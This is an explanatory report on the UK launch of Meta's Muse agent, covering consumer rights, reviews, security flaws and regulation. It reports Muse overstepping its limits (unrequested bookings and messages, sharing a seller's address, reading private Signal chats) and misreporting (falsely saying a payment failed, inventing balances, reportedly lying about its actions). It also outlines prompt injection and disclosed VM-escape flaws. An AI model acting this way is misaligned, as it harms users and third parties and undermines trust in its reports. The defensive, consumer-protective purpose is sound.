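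The Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013, which create this right, don't remove it from someone who uses an agent. They also require a shop to make the customer explicitly acknowledge that placing an order means having to pay, usually with a button labelled "buy now" or similar. If the shop doesn't do this, the order doesn't bind the customer. This rule is hard to apply to agents, because the customer may never see the label when Muse presses the button. A shop would probably argue that approving the payment counts as acknowledgement, but this too is untested.

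If the agent picks the wrong product, Link refers the customer to the agent's maker, here Meta. It's worth reporting the mistake, but Meta may not offer a refund, so the customer shouldn't let the 14 days run out while waiting for an answer. The customer could in principle bring a legal claim that Meta provided a poor service, and this would probably be easier for a paying subscriber, but it would rarely be worth the trouble for a pair of boots.

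Link has purchase protections of its own, and Meta said in September that Muse was the first AI agent they covered. PPC Land found these limits per claim on Link's website:

- £500 for damage, loss or theft
- £250 for returns without a fee
- £500 if the price drops
- £1,000 for a refund guarantee

The amounts were in pounds even though Muse was then available only in America, and the page carried a notice that the feature was unavailable in the reader's region. Neither Meta nor Stripe appears to have confirmed that British purchases through Muse qualify for cover. An insurance partner also decides whether each claim qualifies, so shoppers can't count on being covered.

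The shop might send a refund to the one-time card, which no longer works for purchases, and Link then has to pass the money to the customer's real card or account. Customers should keep the shop's refund confirmation with the date, amount and reference number, because Link asks for it if the refund doesn't arrive.

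## Errors, unwanted actions and security risks

People in North America had been using Muse for eleven weeks when it reached the UK. Reviewers there found it good at searching an inbox or repeating a search every day, but much less reliable at completing a purchase. Muse also did things nobody had asked for, and some of the most detailed complaints came from Meta's own employees.

### What Meta's staff reported

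Six days before the UK launch, Reuters published an investigation based on more than two dozen internal posts about "undesired actions" by Muse. Many of the posts came from a group where Meta employees report problems to the team building the agent, according to Paul (2026), in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*. Employees described messages about a childcare request they had not made and products they had not ordered. One employee was chatting with Muse about the weather for fishing when it gave him balances, to the cent, for accounts at two American banks. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared the balances were someone else's.

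*An extreme privacy violation* (Constantin, 2026) describes two more of the Reuters cases. One employee said Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Another said Muse had offered to message the seller of a coffee table, and that this was "not my conversation".

Muse may have sent the stray messages because it mixed up accounts and showed people's private details to strangers, or it may have made the details up. In early November a member of Meta's Superintelligence team told colleagues that the details appeared to be made up. Muse has built-in prompts to start conversations between sessions, and it seemed to be inventing things to say. The invented messages tended to be about money, security or safety, and some people received updates on their Bitcoin balances.

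Meta's explanation is plausible, since AI models often make up precise figures. Ma (2026), in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*, treats it as confirmed. But Paul writes that Reuters could not establish whether the balances were real, and Meta does not appear to have published evidence that would settle it. Anyone who gets such a message may want to take a screenshot, report it to Meta and check the balance in their bank's own app.

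Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, called the cases "isolated incidents". He said many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations, or things an AI model makes up, and that Meta had already dealt with them. Meta also told Ma that employees test different versions of Muse from the public one, with some functions that are not available elsewhere.

Two dozen posts aren't enough to work out how often Muse goes wrong, because nobody outside Meta knows how many tasks the employees gave it. Muse had passed 10 million downloads by November, so even rare errors could affect many people. If a million users each gave it one job a day and it seriously mishandled one job in 10,000 (both invented figures), 100 people would be affected every day.

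### How Muse read Signal messages

One of the employees' complaints certainly involved more than hallucination. Muse reminded a woman to reply to her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, although she did not remember giving it access to other apps. To see whether Muse could do this, Reuters tested it with help from Signal employees and from the AI Now Institute, a non-profit research group concerned with the social effects of AI.

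Muse read Signal messages on an Android phone through its permission to see notifications, and on a Mac through the computer's accessibility and screenshot tools. The same requests failed on an iPhone. Signal's encryption doesn't prevent this on Android, because the phone shows the text in a notification, which an app with notification access can read.

A Meta employee found that Muse had notification access on Android by default, but Meta told Ma that Android users must opt in and that Mac users must confirm their choice again in the computer's settings. People may well have agreed during setup without realising that "notifications" included the text of private messages. The difference between staff and public versions probably doesn't explain the Reuters result, since Signal's staff would presumably have used the public one.

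This matters to anyone who has been careful about connected accounts. Muse read the messages without using Connector, Meta's tool for linking other services, so the list of connected accounts in Muse may not show everything it can read. Users should also check the device:

- On Android, search the phone's settings for "notification access" and turn it off for Muse. This permission lets an app read other apps' notifications and is separate from letting Muse send its own.
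- On a Mac, open Privacy & Security in System Settings and check whether Muse appears under Accessibility or screen recording.
- In Signal, set notifications to hide the sender's name and the message.

Paul reports that Apple changed its operating system in the week of the investigation to give people more control over how agents use their data. A columnist for Inc. magazine had accused Muse of reading private chats in the Messages app on his Mac. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* probably describes the same case, and says Muse also lied about what it was doing.

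### What hands-on tests found

PYMNTS blamed the failure of its Amazon, pizza and restaurant errands on the access and setup each job required, rather than on Muse's reasoning. Muse needed the Amazon login to see past orders, and Gmail and Calendar each required a separate connection. Placing the Amazon order by hand took less than 30 seconds.

A longer test went much better. In *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, Radochia (2026) asked Muse for a digest of news stories every couple of hours and a twice-daily eBay search for vintage electronics. The eBay search replaced about 30 minutes of browsing each evening. Muse also searched a crowded Gmail inbox for offers of products to review, found an important one that Radochia had missed, and kept track of the replies. Together, these jobs used about 6 per cent of the weekly free allowance each day.

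Email was also where Muse succeeded in TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, published in late September. Muse found an important message that the reviewer, Lance Ulanoff, had overlooked, then drafted a reply, edited it with him and sent it.

The successful jobs mostly involved reading and searching, where Muse needs few permissions and errors do little harm. All three failed errands were meant to end in a transaction on another company's system. One would expect this pattern from an agent, but the tests are too small to measure the difference. Even if Muse could complete half of all such errands, it would fail three in a row one time in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125). The three errands were also not independent, since all relied on the same new service in the same week, and one checkout fault could have stopped more than one of them.

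The successes don't show how thorough Muse is, because a reviewer can see the missed email that it found but not any others it overlooked. A user could test this by asking Muse to find every email from a school in October, then running the same search by hand. If Muse finds nine out of eleven, it may be good enough for spotting forgotten messages but not for tracking deadlines.

Small tests are better at showing which mistakes are possible than how often they happen. One double booking is enough to show that Muse can make them and that users need to check for them.

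### When Muse misunderstands the request

Some of the items in Radochia's first eBay results were in bad condition, and others did not match what he wanted. He then told Muse to include only items that were new in the box or in excellent condition, sort them by newest first, and leave out auctions without a "Buy It Now" price. He wrote that it worked perfectly after that.

This kind of mistake is hard to notice because Muse has correctly done a slightly different job from the one the user wanted. A request for "a cheap hotel near the station" could produce a well-priced hotel near the wrong station. Users can catch many such errors early by asking Muse to list the conditions it will apply before it starts. They can also check the first results of a repeated job before letting it run every day.

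If the results are wrong, users should say which condition Muse missed. "Only show size 4, and leave out junior size 4½" is more useful than "try again", which gives Muse no new information and uses up more of the allowance. If Muse has already sent an email or bought something based on the misunderstanding, the user needs to write to the recipient or cancel the order, because a better prompt won't undo the action.

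### When a website blocks Muse or breaks

A blocked task may stop at a login page, keep returning to the same step, or end with a vague message that something went wrong. Muse might also switch to another shop, so users who care where they buy should tell it not to.

Companies other than shops are also refusing agents. Ma reports that Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of the American bank JPMorgan Chase, said the bank would not let agents access customers' accounts and act on customers' behalf. Ma also reports that companies' network upgrades to keep agents out may be contributing to a surge in outages, so a site that doesn't work for Muse may be down for everyone.

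The quickest check is to open the site on a phone or laptop. If it works there, the user can finish the job by hand, which may take less time than helping Muse past the obstacle. If the site is down, Muse can try again later. But if Muse stopped after the payment page opened, the user should find out whether the order went through before doing either.

### When Muse reports the wrong result

The Information's *Meta’s Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414* describes an attempt to book two nights at a Marriott hotel in Santa Monica, California. According to Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), an AI-written French summary of the article, Muse said the payment had failed and it had not charged the card, although the payment had gone through. When the reporter showed it a screenshot of the charge, Muse produced a confirmation number, but it had made two bookings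 for the same stay. Hotel staff had to cancel one to save the reporter another $408 plus taxes and fees.

A false report of failure can do more harm than a false report of success, because people naturally try again and may make a duplicate booking. The confirmation number didn't rule out a duplicate, since Muse can give a number for one booking while a second exists.

Before telling Muse to retry, the user should check the company's website or app, where both bookings would appear, and then their bank payments. If they find a duplicate, they should contact the company immediately, since a hotel's free cancellation period may end the next day. Users can also include an instruction in the original request: "If the payment fails or you aren't sure, stop and tell me. Don't try again."

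False reports of success are easier to handle. Muse may say that it has booked a table or sent a form when it has not. Asking "Are you sure?" only produces another unverified statement, so it is better to ask for the reference number and look it up.

### When Muse does more than the user asked

In late September, Matt Robb was selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in Toronto. *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) reports Robb's account that Muse agreed to a very low price and sent the buyer to his building. Robb was out, but Muse's message suggested he was at home. The buyer waited for about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard.

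Meta said that Muse usually asks for permission, but Robb had already given it, at least in part. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* explains that a standing permission let Muse answer Marketplace messages. Robb expected Muse to ask again before arranging a visit, but an ordinary reply could include both the price and the address.

The mistake also wasted the time of a buyer who had never chosen to deal with an agent. Paul had warned at the American launch that errors by an agent with access to real accounts can harm other people as well as its user.

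Permissions usually cover a type of action, such as sending messages, while users tend to think about consequences. Someone selling a bicycle could tell Muse to draft replies for approval, or to answer only questions about the bicycle's size and condition, and handle the address, final price and collection time themselves. An instruction to answer only certain questions is weaker than a permission because Muse can misread or forget it, so approving each message is safer when a stranger may come to the door.

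Signs of an unwanted action often appear outside Muse, such as a reply to an email the user never wrote, a calendar entry they don't recognise, or a payment alert from the bank. The first step is to stop the task and withdraw the permission, so that Muse can't repeat the action or make it worse by trying to fix it. Next, the user should contact whoever received the message, booking or payment. A host might agree to cancel a mistaken booking if contacted within a few minutes, even if it is non-refundable under the terms. The user can then use Muse's log to help work out what happened.

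Paul reports that Meta's terms of service hold users responsible for what their agent does.

### Why prompt injection is hard to prevent

An attacker can also make Muse do something its user never asked for. In a prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions for an AI agent into something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the user may see nothing unusual.

A person who reads "forward this to your bank" in a stranger's email knows that the stranger wrote it, but an AI model has to work that out from the text. A database can treat what a customer types into a form as data and never as a command. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that AI models have no equivalent separation, and that prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions like the one in that email, may never be fully fixed.

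An agent that reads email is particularly exposed because anyone who knows the user's address can send it text. Web pages pose a similar risk because Muse may open dozens of them while comparing prices, including some the user would never have visited.

Sheasha writes that Meta trained the model to be aware of prompt injection, and tested Sentinel and Muse's other defences with simulated attacks and a private scheme that paid outside researchers for finding flaws. Meta opened the scheme to everyone on the day of the American launch, offering up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects a single user. The size of the reward suggests that Meta takes the problem seriously and expects people to find more cases.

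Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* acknowledged that the first version of the model was susceptible to prompt injection when working as an agent, as were many of its competitors. Meta has released several versions since then, and the finished agent has defences that the model alone lacks. But Meta does not appear to have published how often attacks succeed against Muse itself. Switching to another company's agent wouldn't avoid the problem. The security company PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider in *FrontierBreach*, its test based on office work.

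Even a very good filter lets some attacks through when attackers send them in large numbers. If a filter stops 99 per cent of malicious emails and a criminal sends one to each of 10,000 Muse users, about 100 would get through. The other defences would then have to stop the harm, and the last of them is often a person looking at an approval request.

Users should be suspicious of any request from Muse that doesn't follow from the task they gave it. If Muse is comparing kettles and asks to send an email, they should refuse, even if Muse gives a sensible reason, because an attacker may have supplied both the request and the reason. Other warning signs are an unfamiliar recipient, a new delivery address or a sudden need for another account.

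After refusing, the user should stop the task, disconnect the accounts it was using, and check the log and sent mail for anything that has already gone out. If that includes private information, they should contact the company concerned and change any exposed passwords. Reporting the case to Meta may protect other people who receive the same message.

Users can also limit the risk by disconnecting accounts that a task doesn't require. For example, someone who connected their inbox for a refund last week could disconnect it before asking Muse to search unfamiliar websites for a present. An injected instruction then couldn't make Muse reveal the inbox, though it might still affect anything else in Muse's files.

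### Security flaws found since August

Prompt injection exploits the way AI models read text. Researchers and Meta's engineers have also found ordinary software flaws in Muse, and approving requests carefully may do nothing to protect against them.

The most serious problems date from before the American launch. Koebler (2026) reports in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that Meta's engineers found several weaknesses in the barrier around users' virtual machines. At least one could have let a malicious user reach sensitive internal Meta databases. This type of flaw could also let one person's agent reach another's machine, which Meta has promised can't happen.

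Meta started an urgent repair effort on 27 August, less than two weeks before the launch, and it continued for several weeks, according to an internal post by Meta executives. The work was therefore still going on after the public had started using Muse. An anonymous source at the company told Koebler that staff were rushing out "half-baked protections", and that many senior engineers considered a massive data breach inevitable. That is one person's account, and Koebler notes that a security push before a big launch isn't necessarily unusual.

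Outsiders found more flaws after the launch:

- On 21 September the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed a flaw in Muse's Mac app. Malicious software already running on the computer could take control of the user's agent, and Wardle showed that it could then find the location of a linked iPhone. Meta fixed the app within a day, according to Columbus (2026), in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*.
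- Later that week, news emerged of a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine. A researcher had reported it through Meta's reward scheme. Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026) says that Meta was adding a clearer safety warning to Muse in response.
- On the day of the UK launch, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*, reported that researchers at NebuSec had found a chain of flaws that could expose a user's private chats through a single malicious web page.

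No published report appears to describe criminals using any of these flaws against Muse users. Researchers normally find many problems in a popular new product, especially when its maker pays up to $300,000 for the worst ones. Still, Muse holds far more private information than most three-month-old apps, and several of the flaws affected the barriers meant to protect that information.

Users can't inspect those barriers, but they can install updates promptly and keep suspicious software off their phone or computer. They can also limit how much a future flaw would expose. An attacker who broke into a virtual machine used only for comparing prices would find a few shopping lists, but might find bank letters, medical appointments and copies of a passport in one that had been connected to an inbox for a year.

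## How UK reviewers and the public received Muse

The first British reviewers to test Muse found that it looked things up well but was bad at buying them, much as American reviewers had. Some people refused to install it, without first finding out whether it worked. Others tried it and objected to its manner or to how much access to their personal information it requested. Nobody appears to have published the number of UK users.

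### The BBC's week with Muse

A BBC reporter used Muse for a week before the UK launch, for errands including shopping on Amazon and finding a train. Waiting for Amazon's site, which blocks Muse, took an hour. Muse found train tickets but couldn't book them through the app the reporter normally uses. It also often stopped to ask for approval.

The Amazon failure was predictable, since the block affects every Muse user, however they word the request. The hour Muse spent trying is more worrying, because a person who can't get into one shop would try another, and Meta says it trained Muse Spark 1.3 to turn to the user when it gets stuck. Users can set their own limit, for example by adding "If you can't get into a site within five minutes, stop and tell me."

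Muse did the more tedious half of the train booking, and the reporter could still buy the ticket manually. Booking somewhere else might also have worked, but a traveller's usual app often holds their railcard, their saved payment card and, on the day, their ticket. The test doesn't rule out that Muse can book trains, because Trainline is one of Meta's launch partners and its connection may not have been working before the launch.

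The approval requests are harder to judge from a single week. A new user has given Muse no standing permissions, so the first week is probably the most annoying.

### An Edinburgh test, two days after the launch

The most detailed account of the public UK version is Girdwood's *Testing Meta's Muse AI in Edinburgh* (2026), published on 26 November by the local listings site Edinburgh Reviews. Girdwood writes that several colleagues refused to put Muse on their phones. He called their position defensible and tested Muse on his own phone.

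Girdwood first asked Muse to find him somewhere to eat. A voucher scheme in Leith and Newhaven was selling £10 of spending for £5 at a long list of pubs, cafes and shops. He gave Muse the list and asked which places took online bookings and were near where he wanted to be. Muse found the right venue within seconds.

He then asked Muse what to do for Hogmanay, the Scottish New Year, and it suggested a ceilidh, an evening of traditional dancing. Girdwood replied that his severe arthritis makes dancing painful. Muse apologised and instead suggested a party at The Pitt, a street food market. It correctly found that the cheapest tickets had gone but the second batch was still on sale, and offered to buy tickets from that batch.

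Girdwood told Muse to go ahead and watched its cursor move around the ticket seller's website in a browser inside the app. Muse couldn't get through the checkout, so he bought the tickets himself for £33.11 each, including the booking fee. The next batch was priced at £38.53. Someone who had left Muse unattended and come back after the second batch sold out would have paid £5.42 more per ticket or missed the party, so it makes sense to stay and watch when buying anything that might sell out.

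Girdwood blames the ticketing company, Citizen Ticket, and expects the big booking platforms to make their sites work with agents eventually. He may be right about Citizen Ticket, but one failed checkout isn't enough to tell whether the site, Muse or the payment method was at fault. Payment is a possible cause because Link's agent wallet didn't yet list the UK as a supported country the day before the launch.

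The voice mode impressed him most. When he rambled, Muse asked sharp follow-up questions that helped him order his thoughts. It also has at least a dozen Scottish accents. When asked to demonstrate them, it wrote a short script, chose five masculine and five feminine voices and made a video, but it mispronounced "Edinburgh".

Girdwood thought Muse was more proactive than any other AI then available in the UK. That comparison may be out of date, because OpenAI launched a rival assistant, Dots, in Britain on 2 December, six days after his article.

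People at Meta report better experiences with the checkout. The Media Leader's *Will Muse and Dots change shopping as we know it?* (2026) quotes a LinkedIn post by Nick Baughan, Meta's director of global agencies, who had used Muse to shop for a particular jumper at a discount and to buy his wife earrings on Vinted, the second-hand marketplace. Vinted isn't among the partners that Meta named for the launch, so if his experience is typical, Muse can sometimes buy things from sites without a partnership. But Baughan was promoting the product, and Meta's staff sometimes use versions of Muse that differ from the public one.

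### Wallpaper*, TechRadar and the missing reviews

Coverage in the design magazine Wallpaper* was less favourable. In *Extended musings on Meta Muse*, published on 28 November, Bell (2026) describes a "virtual furball" that had been trying to get into his business for a couple of weeks. He says the general view is that Muse oversteps, pushes its way into conversations, can be extremely deferential and invents busywork.

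Unneeded suggestions take up users' time, which a test that only counts completed errands would not measure. If Muse saves someone 20 minutes on email but then makes three suggestions they didn't need, each taking five minutes to deal with, it has completed every job but saved the user only five minutes.

Muse's deference is more a matter of taste. It dropped the ceilidh at once, which was exactly what Girdwood wanted. Deferring would be less useful to someone who insists on a 20-minute connection between two London stations and needs to be told it's a bad idea.

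Bell also argues that Muse has no purpose unless people give it access to their inbox, calendar, social media, messages and some banking and shopping services. This seems too strong, because Girdwood's most successful errand needed a publicly available list of restaurants. Muse does more with access to an inbox, but a cautious person can get some use out of it without connecting one.

TechRadar, a British-owned technology site, has published opposing opinions of Muse. Four days after the American launch, Moore (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's Muse personal AI agent is a work accessory*, dismissed it as the creation of people who don't do real work, and as a product that would "take the life out of your life". Later that month, after Muse found an important email that its reviewer had overlooked, TechRadar ran a headline predicting that personal agents would probably change the world. Both pieces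 came out at least two months before British readers could try the agent, and both are about more than Muse. Moore objects that the chores Meta wants to take over are part of life, which would still be true if Muse handled checkout perfectly.

Longer tests of the UK service are scarce. Which?, the consumer organisation whose product tests many British shoppers rely on, doesn't appear to have reviewed Muse, and the Guardian and The Times don't seem to have published hands-on tests. No published test seems to cover a Sainsbury's basket or an easyJet booking, so it is unclear whether Muse handles errands with Meta's partners better than other errands, as it ought to.

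### How many people use it

The Media Leader wrote on 3 December that it was not yet clear how many UK users Muse had. Since then, neither Meta nor the firms that track app downloads appear to have published a British figure, an app-store rank or an average rating. The available numbers come from North America and measure different things.

| When | Where | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | US | 10 million downloads | The Media Leader |
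| October | US | 2.1 million daily users | The Media Leader |
| 9 November | US and Canada | 11 million users | Ingham |
| End of November | Apparently the US | 5.2 million daily users | The Media Leader |
| Early December | UK | None published | |

In October, Muse had about one daily user for every five downloads, so most people who had installed it weren't opening it on a typical day. The number of daily users then grew about two and a half times in less than two months, which is decent evidence that Muse outlasted the initial curiosity in America. The figures don't show what people use it for, and someone who chats to it every evening counts the same as someone who lets it do the weekly shop.

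Muse took about 40 days to reach 10 million American downloads. The UK has roughly a fifth of the US population, so the same rate of take-up would mean about 2 million British downloads by 3 January, though this is a yardstick rather than a forecast. Downloads may be a poor measure of use in Britain, where WhatsApp is extremely popular, because people can use Muse inside WhatsApp without downloading anything, so it could rank low in the app charts and still have plenty of users.

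### Would people let an agent spend their money?

There doesn't seem to be a British poll about Muse either. The closest evidence comes from the US, where Sataua (2026), in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*, reported for Fortune three days after the US launch that most consumers say they don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money.

In the poll, "spending my money" could mean an agent that buys things while its owner is asleep, or one that fills a basket and waits for approval. Muse is meant to wait for approval, so someone could give the majority answer and still be comfortable with how Muse works. Someone else might give the same answer because they don't believe Muse will wait.

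In March 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, published a survey of about 3,500 UK residents on AI in general. Seventy-two per cent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. The survey came out 20 months before Muse launched, and the question wasn't about agents, but the result suggests that many people's willingness to use something like Muse depends partly on who supervises it, as well as on what it can do.

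Pollsters would learn more by asking half their sample about "an AI agent" and the other half about "Meta's AI agent", with the rest of the question unchanged. If, for example, 40 per cent of the first group and 25 per cent of the second said they would let the agent read their email, the 15-point gap would be a fair estimate of how much Meta's name puts people off.

### Campaigners, shops and politicians

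The Norwegian Consumer Council gave the clearest warning about Muse from a consumer group on 29 September, eight weeks before the UK launch. Finn Myrstad of the council said it was not reassuring that researchers had already found security holes (Mehammer, 2026, *Forbrukerrådet advarer mot Meta Muse*). Researchers have since reported more flaws, including one on the day of the UK launch, which supports his concern.

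Child-safety campaigners object more to the Muse character than to the software. Meta describes Muse as a productivity assistant for adults, but it looks like a toy that its owner can dress up. TechRadar's *Is Mark Zuckerberg's cute new AI assistant a surveillance trap?*, published on 13 November, reports warnings from campaigners and AI experts that Muse and its keychain companion, Muse Charm, create severe risks for children and teenagers. It also raises concerns about always-on microphones and ambient recording. A strict age check would address part of this objection, but it would not prevent a parent's Muse from listening to a child in the same room.

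TechRadar reported on launch day, in *‘Privacy must be built into consumer-facing agentic products’*, that Muse had already drawn widespread criticism for the amount of data it can access. The most detailed criticism still comes from the US, from EPIC and from journalists who read Muse's internal instructions. British privacy groups may well share these concerns, but none appears to have published an equally detailed case about the UK service.

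Retailers with a deal have been much warmer. Sainsbury's and easyJet welcomed Muse as a new way for customers to reach them. The terms suit Sainsbury's because, as Business Quarter reports, orders still go through the supermarket's own checkout, so it may gain customers without giving up control of the sale. Amazon still does not give Muse access.

Girdwood thinks independent venues in Edinburgh can leave the technical work to booking platforms, but that accurate opening hours, clear menus and online booking will start to affect how much business AI agents send them. He also points out that using AI can drive customers away. Some businesses in the city have been harshly criticised for using AI-generated posters and marketing, and a cafe that advertised its readiness for Muse might annoy the same people.

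According to The Media Leader, advertisers are also unsure how agents will take in marketing material and how far they will shorten the route from wanting something to buying it. An advert beside search results is worth less if nobody looks at the results. This concern grows as Muse improves, so good reviews give the advertising industry little reassurance.

No prominent British politician appears to have taken a public position on Muse itself, as opposed to AI in general, in its first two weeks.

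### Is the problem Muse or Meta?

Several of these objections apply to AI agents of any kind. A failed checkout, for example, would be just as irritating if another company owned Muse. Distrust of Meta's promise to keep conversations away from its advertising systems would mostly disappear under another owner, or at least shift to that owner.

| Objection | Would it apply under another owner? | UK evidence from the first two weeks |
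|---|---|---|
| It can't finish purchases | Yes | A few failures, and a success reported by a Meta executive |
| It interrupts or creates busywork | Yes, unless the new owner redesigned it | Reviewers' impressions |
| It needs access to private accounts | Yes, for jobs such as sorting email | One useful errand that needed no private account |
| It has security flaws | Yes, until someone fixes them | A newly reported flaw, but no known attack on users |
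| It appeals to children | Yes, if it kept the cuddly design | No figures on underage use |
| Meta may misuse the data | No, though the new owner might | None either way |

The early evidence is limited and mainly about performance, such as whether a checkout fails. Reviewers can't tell from using Muse whether Meta has used their inbox for something it promised not to, because the agent could complete a week of errands without error either way. Only audits, regulators or leaks are likely to settle that question. Meta has agreed to report to the ICO on how the technology and users' experience develop, which may eventually help.

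The reviews can explain little about why Girdwood's colleagues refused Muse. They hadn't used it, so its performance on their phones can't have been the reason, but they might distrust Meta, dislike AI, or not want another app. The arrival of Dots, OpenAI's agent, makes such refusals a little easier to interpret. Someone who refuses Muse but gives Dots the same access probably objects to Meta, while someone who refuses both probably objects to agents. The comparison is imperfect because Muse is free and Dots is only for adults with a ChatGPT Plus or Pro subscription, so someone who dislikes Meta might still avoid Dots because of the price.

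## What UK regulators require of Meta

Meta did not need a regulator's permission to launch Muse in the UK, which has no licence for AI agents and no general AI law. Regulators instead apply existing rules on consumer contracts, personal data and financial services. They talked to Meta before the launch and say they are still monitoring Muse, but none has announced that it approved the product.

### From the March guidance to launch day

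The CMA, which enforces consumer law, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* on 9 March 2026. The guidance is for businesses whose agents answer customers' questions, process refunds, recommend products or run marketing campaigns. A business is responsible for what such an agent does even if another company built it, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) explains. The guidance isn't legally binding, according to RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), but the consumer law behind it is.

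This guidance suits a shop's own agent better than it suits Muse. If a shop's agent wrongly refuses a refund, the shop is as responsible as it would be if an employee had refused it. Muse acts for the customer, so if it orders the wrong boots, the shop may not be at fault. The CMA's launch-day statement deals more directly with companies that supply agents to the public.

The data protection regulator, the ICO, gave its early views on agents in January. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the ICO explicitly did not intend them as guidance or formal expectations. On 8 October the ICO opened a six-week call for evidence. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that it had also contacted Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic about recent tests and launches of agents. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of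 technology regulation, said an agent's autonomy was "not an excuse for poor compliance". The call closed on 20 November, four days before Meta launched Muse in Britain, so the ICO had little time to use the answers before the launch.

The CMA and ICO work with Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services, through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). On 30 October the four published the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal agents. (The competition investigation that the CMA (2026) opened the same day concerns Meta's terms for publishers and other businesses, not Muse.)

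On 16 November the four regulators wrote to the Chancellor, two other secretaries of state and the AI minister. The DRCF (2026) describes the letter as an update on their joint work that also covers what they expect of firms bringing agents to market. The regulators wrote that some firms had come forward early, but that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted in Loosemore (2026), *Latest Agentic Score*). That sentence names no companies, so it isn't evidence that Meta was late.

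A letter to ministers creates no new duties for Meta. On 24 November the CMA and ICO published statements about Muse, and the FCA published a page on agents in general. The FCA named no company, according to The News International's *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026). Ofcom does not appear to have issued a statement on launch day.

### The terms Meta changed

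The CMA (2026) says it talked to Meta for several weeks before the launch, after Meta told it of the plan. They discussed how Meta's terms should reflect consumers' legal rights. Meta then changed the terms "to make them fairer for consumers".

The public cannot tell what changed in the terms. Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) reports that the CMA named no clauses and published no comparison of the two versions, and Meta doesn't appear to have published one either. The CMA describes talks rather than an order, despite the word "required" in that headline. "Fairer" means only that the terms improved, and the CMA has not said that every clause is now fair.

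One likely issue is who is responsible for the agent's mistakes. The CMA says terms should not surprise people about "where responsibility lies if something goes wrong". Reuters reported before the UK launch that Meta's terms hold users responsible for what their agent does, but it is unclear whether the UK terms still include that clause or what it now covers.

If Muse books the same hotel room twice, a clause making the user responsible could mean that the user owes the hotel for both bookings. This is often reasonable, since the hotel couldn't have known that the second was a mistake. The clause could also mean that Meta owes the user nothing, even if Meta's carelessness caused the error. This is much harder to defend, because the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires a company that supplies a service under a contract to use reasonable care and skill, and the company can't exclude that duty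 in its terms.

The Act also has a general fairness test, under which a term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it tilts the balance of rights significantly against the consumer. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, even if the CMA has taken no action. So a line in Meta's terms may not prevent a claim by someone who loses £400 to a duplicate booking, though proving that Meta was careless would be difficult.

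Users may want to save a copy of the terms when they join and whenever Meta updates them, because the version in force when Muse made the mistake usually applies in a dispute.

### What the CMA expects of Muse

The CMA wants Meta to explain Muse's risks and limits when people sign up, and to give them the relevant information again when they face a choice. Users need to understand what could happen if they give Muse more access to their information or more freedom to act, and they must be able to change that access and freedom easily. Meta's marketing and terms should also match what Muse does. The CMA reasons that an agent's supplier will always know far more about it than the customer.

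Several incidents before the UK launch show where Meta may have difficulty meeting these requirements. The CMA has not ruled on any of these incidents, and Meta may have fixed some of the underlying problems for British users.

| What the CMA expects | A case that tests it |
|---|---|
| Users learn about risks and limits when they sign up | Meta began adding a clearer safety warning only after a researcher reported a serious flaw |
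| Users understand what each level of access means | Android users who let Muse see notifications may not realise that this includes private messages |
| Users understand what each level of autonomy means | A seller in Toronto let Muse answer Marketplace messages, and it sent a buyer to his home |
| Users know what effect their choices have | Meta's instructions tell Muse not to mention that a conversation may remain after it "forgets" something |

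The last case looks hardest to defend because Meta's own instructions keep users from learning what their choice did. In the other cases, Meta can argue that a clearer screen would solve the problem.

*UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, said the regulator now needed to examine how Muse works in practice. That is the right thing to examine, because the permission screens could mislead people even if the terms are fair.

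### The ICO's monitoring scheme

Meta has agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme with the ICO. Paul Arnold, the ICO's chief executive, says the scheme will let the regulator scrutinise the technology, the user experience and feedback as Muse develops.

Under the technology heading, the ICO might ask how often hidden instructions in emails get past Muse's defences. Under user experience, it might ask how many people open the training setting and what they think it does. Feedback could include complaints from British users who believe they have seen a stranger's bank balance, as a Meta employee did in the US. These examples are illustrative and don't come from the ICO. It doesn't appear to have announced how often Meta must report, whether any of the reports will be public, or what happens if Meta withholds information.

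The scheme is not an approval, which would mean that the ICO had checked Muse against the law and found that it complied. The ICO rarely gives such approvals under UK data protection law. Companies assess their own products, and must write an impact assessment before using data in a way that is likely to be high-risk. If a company finds a high risk that it can't reduce, it must consult the ICO before going ahead. Software that reads people's inboxes and keeps notes on their friends almost certainly needs an impact assessment, but Meta does not appear to have published one for Muse.

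The scheme is voluntary, so Meta could presumably leave it or decline to answer a question. It would have good reason not to, because the ICO could then send the same question as an information notice, which a company is legally obliged to answer. The ICO can also issue an assessment notice, which obliges a company to accept an audit, or an enforcement notice, which can make it change how it uses personal data or stop using it altogether.

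### What the ICO expects of an agent's maker

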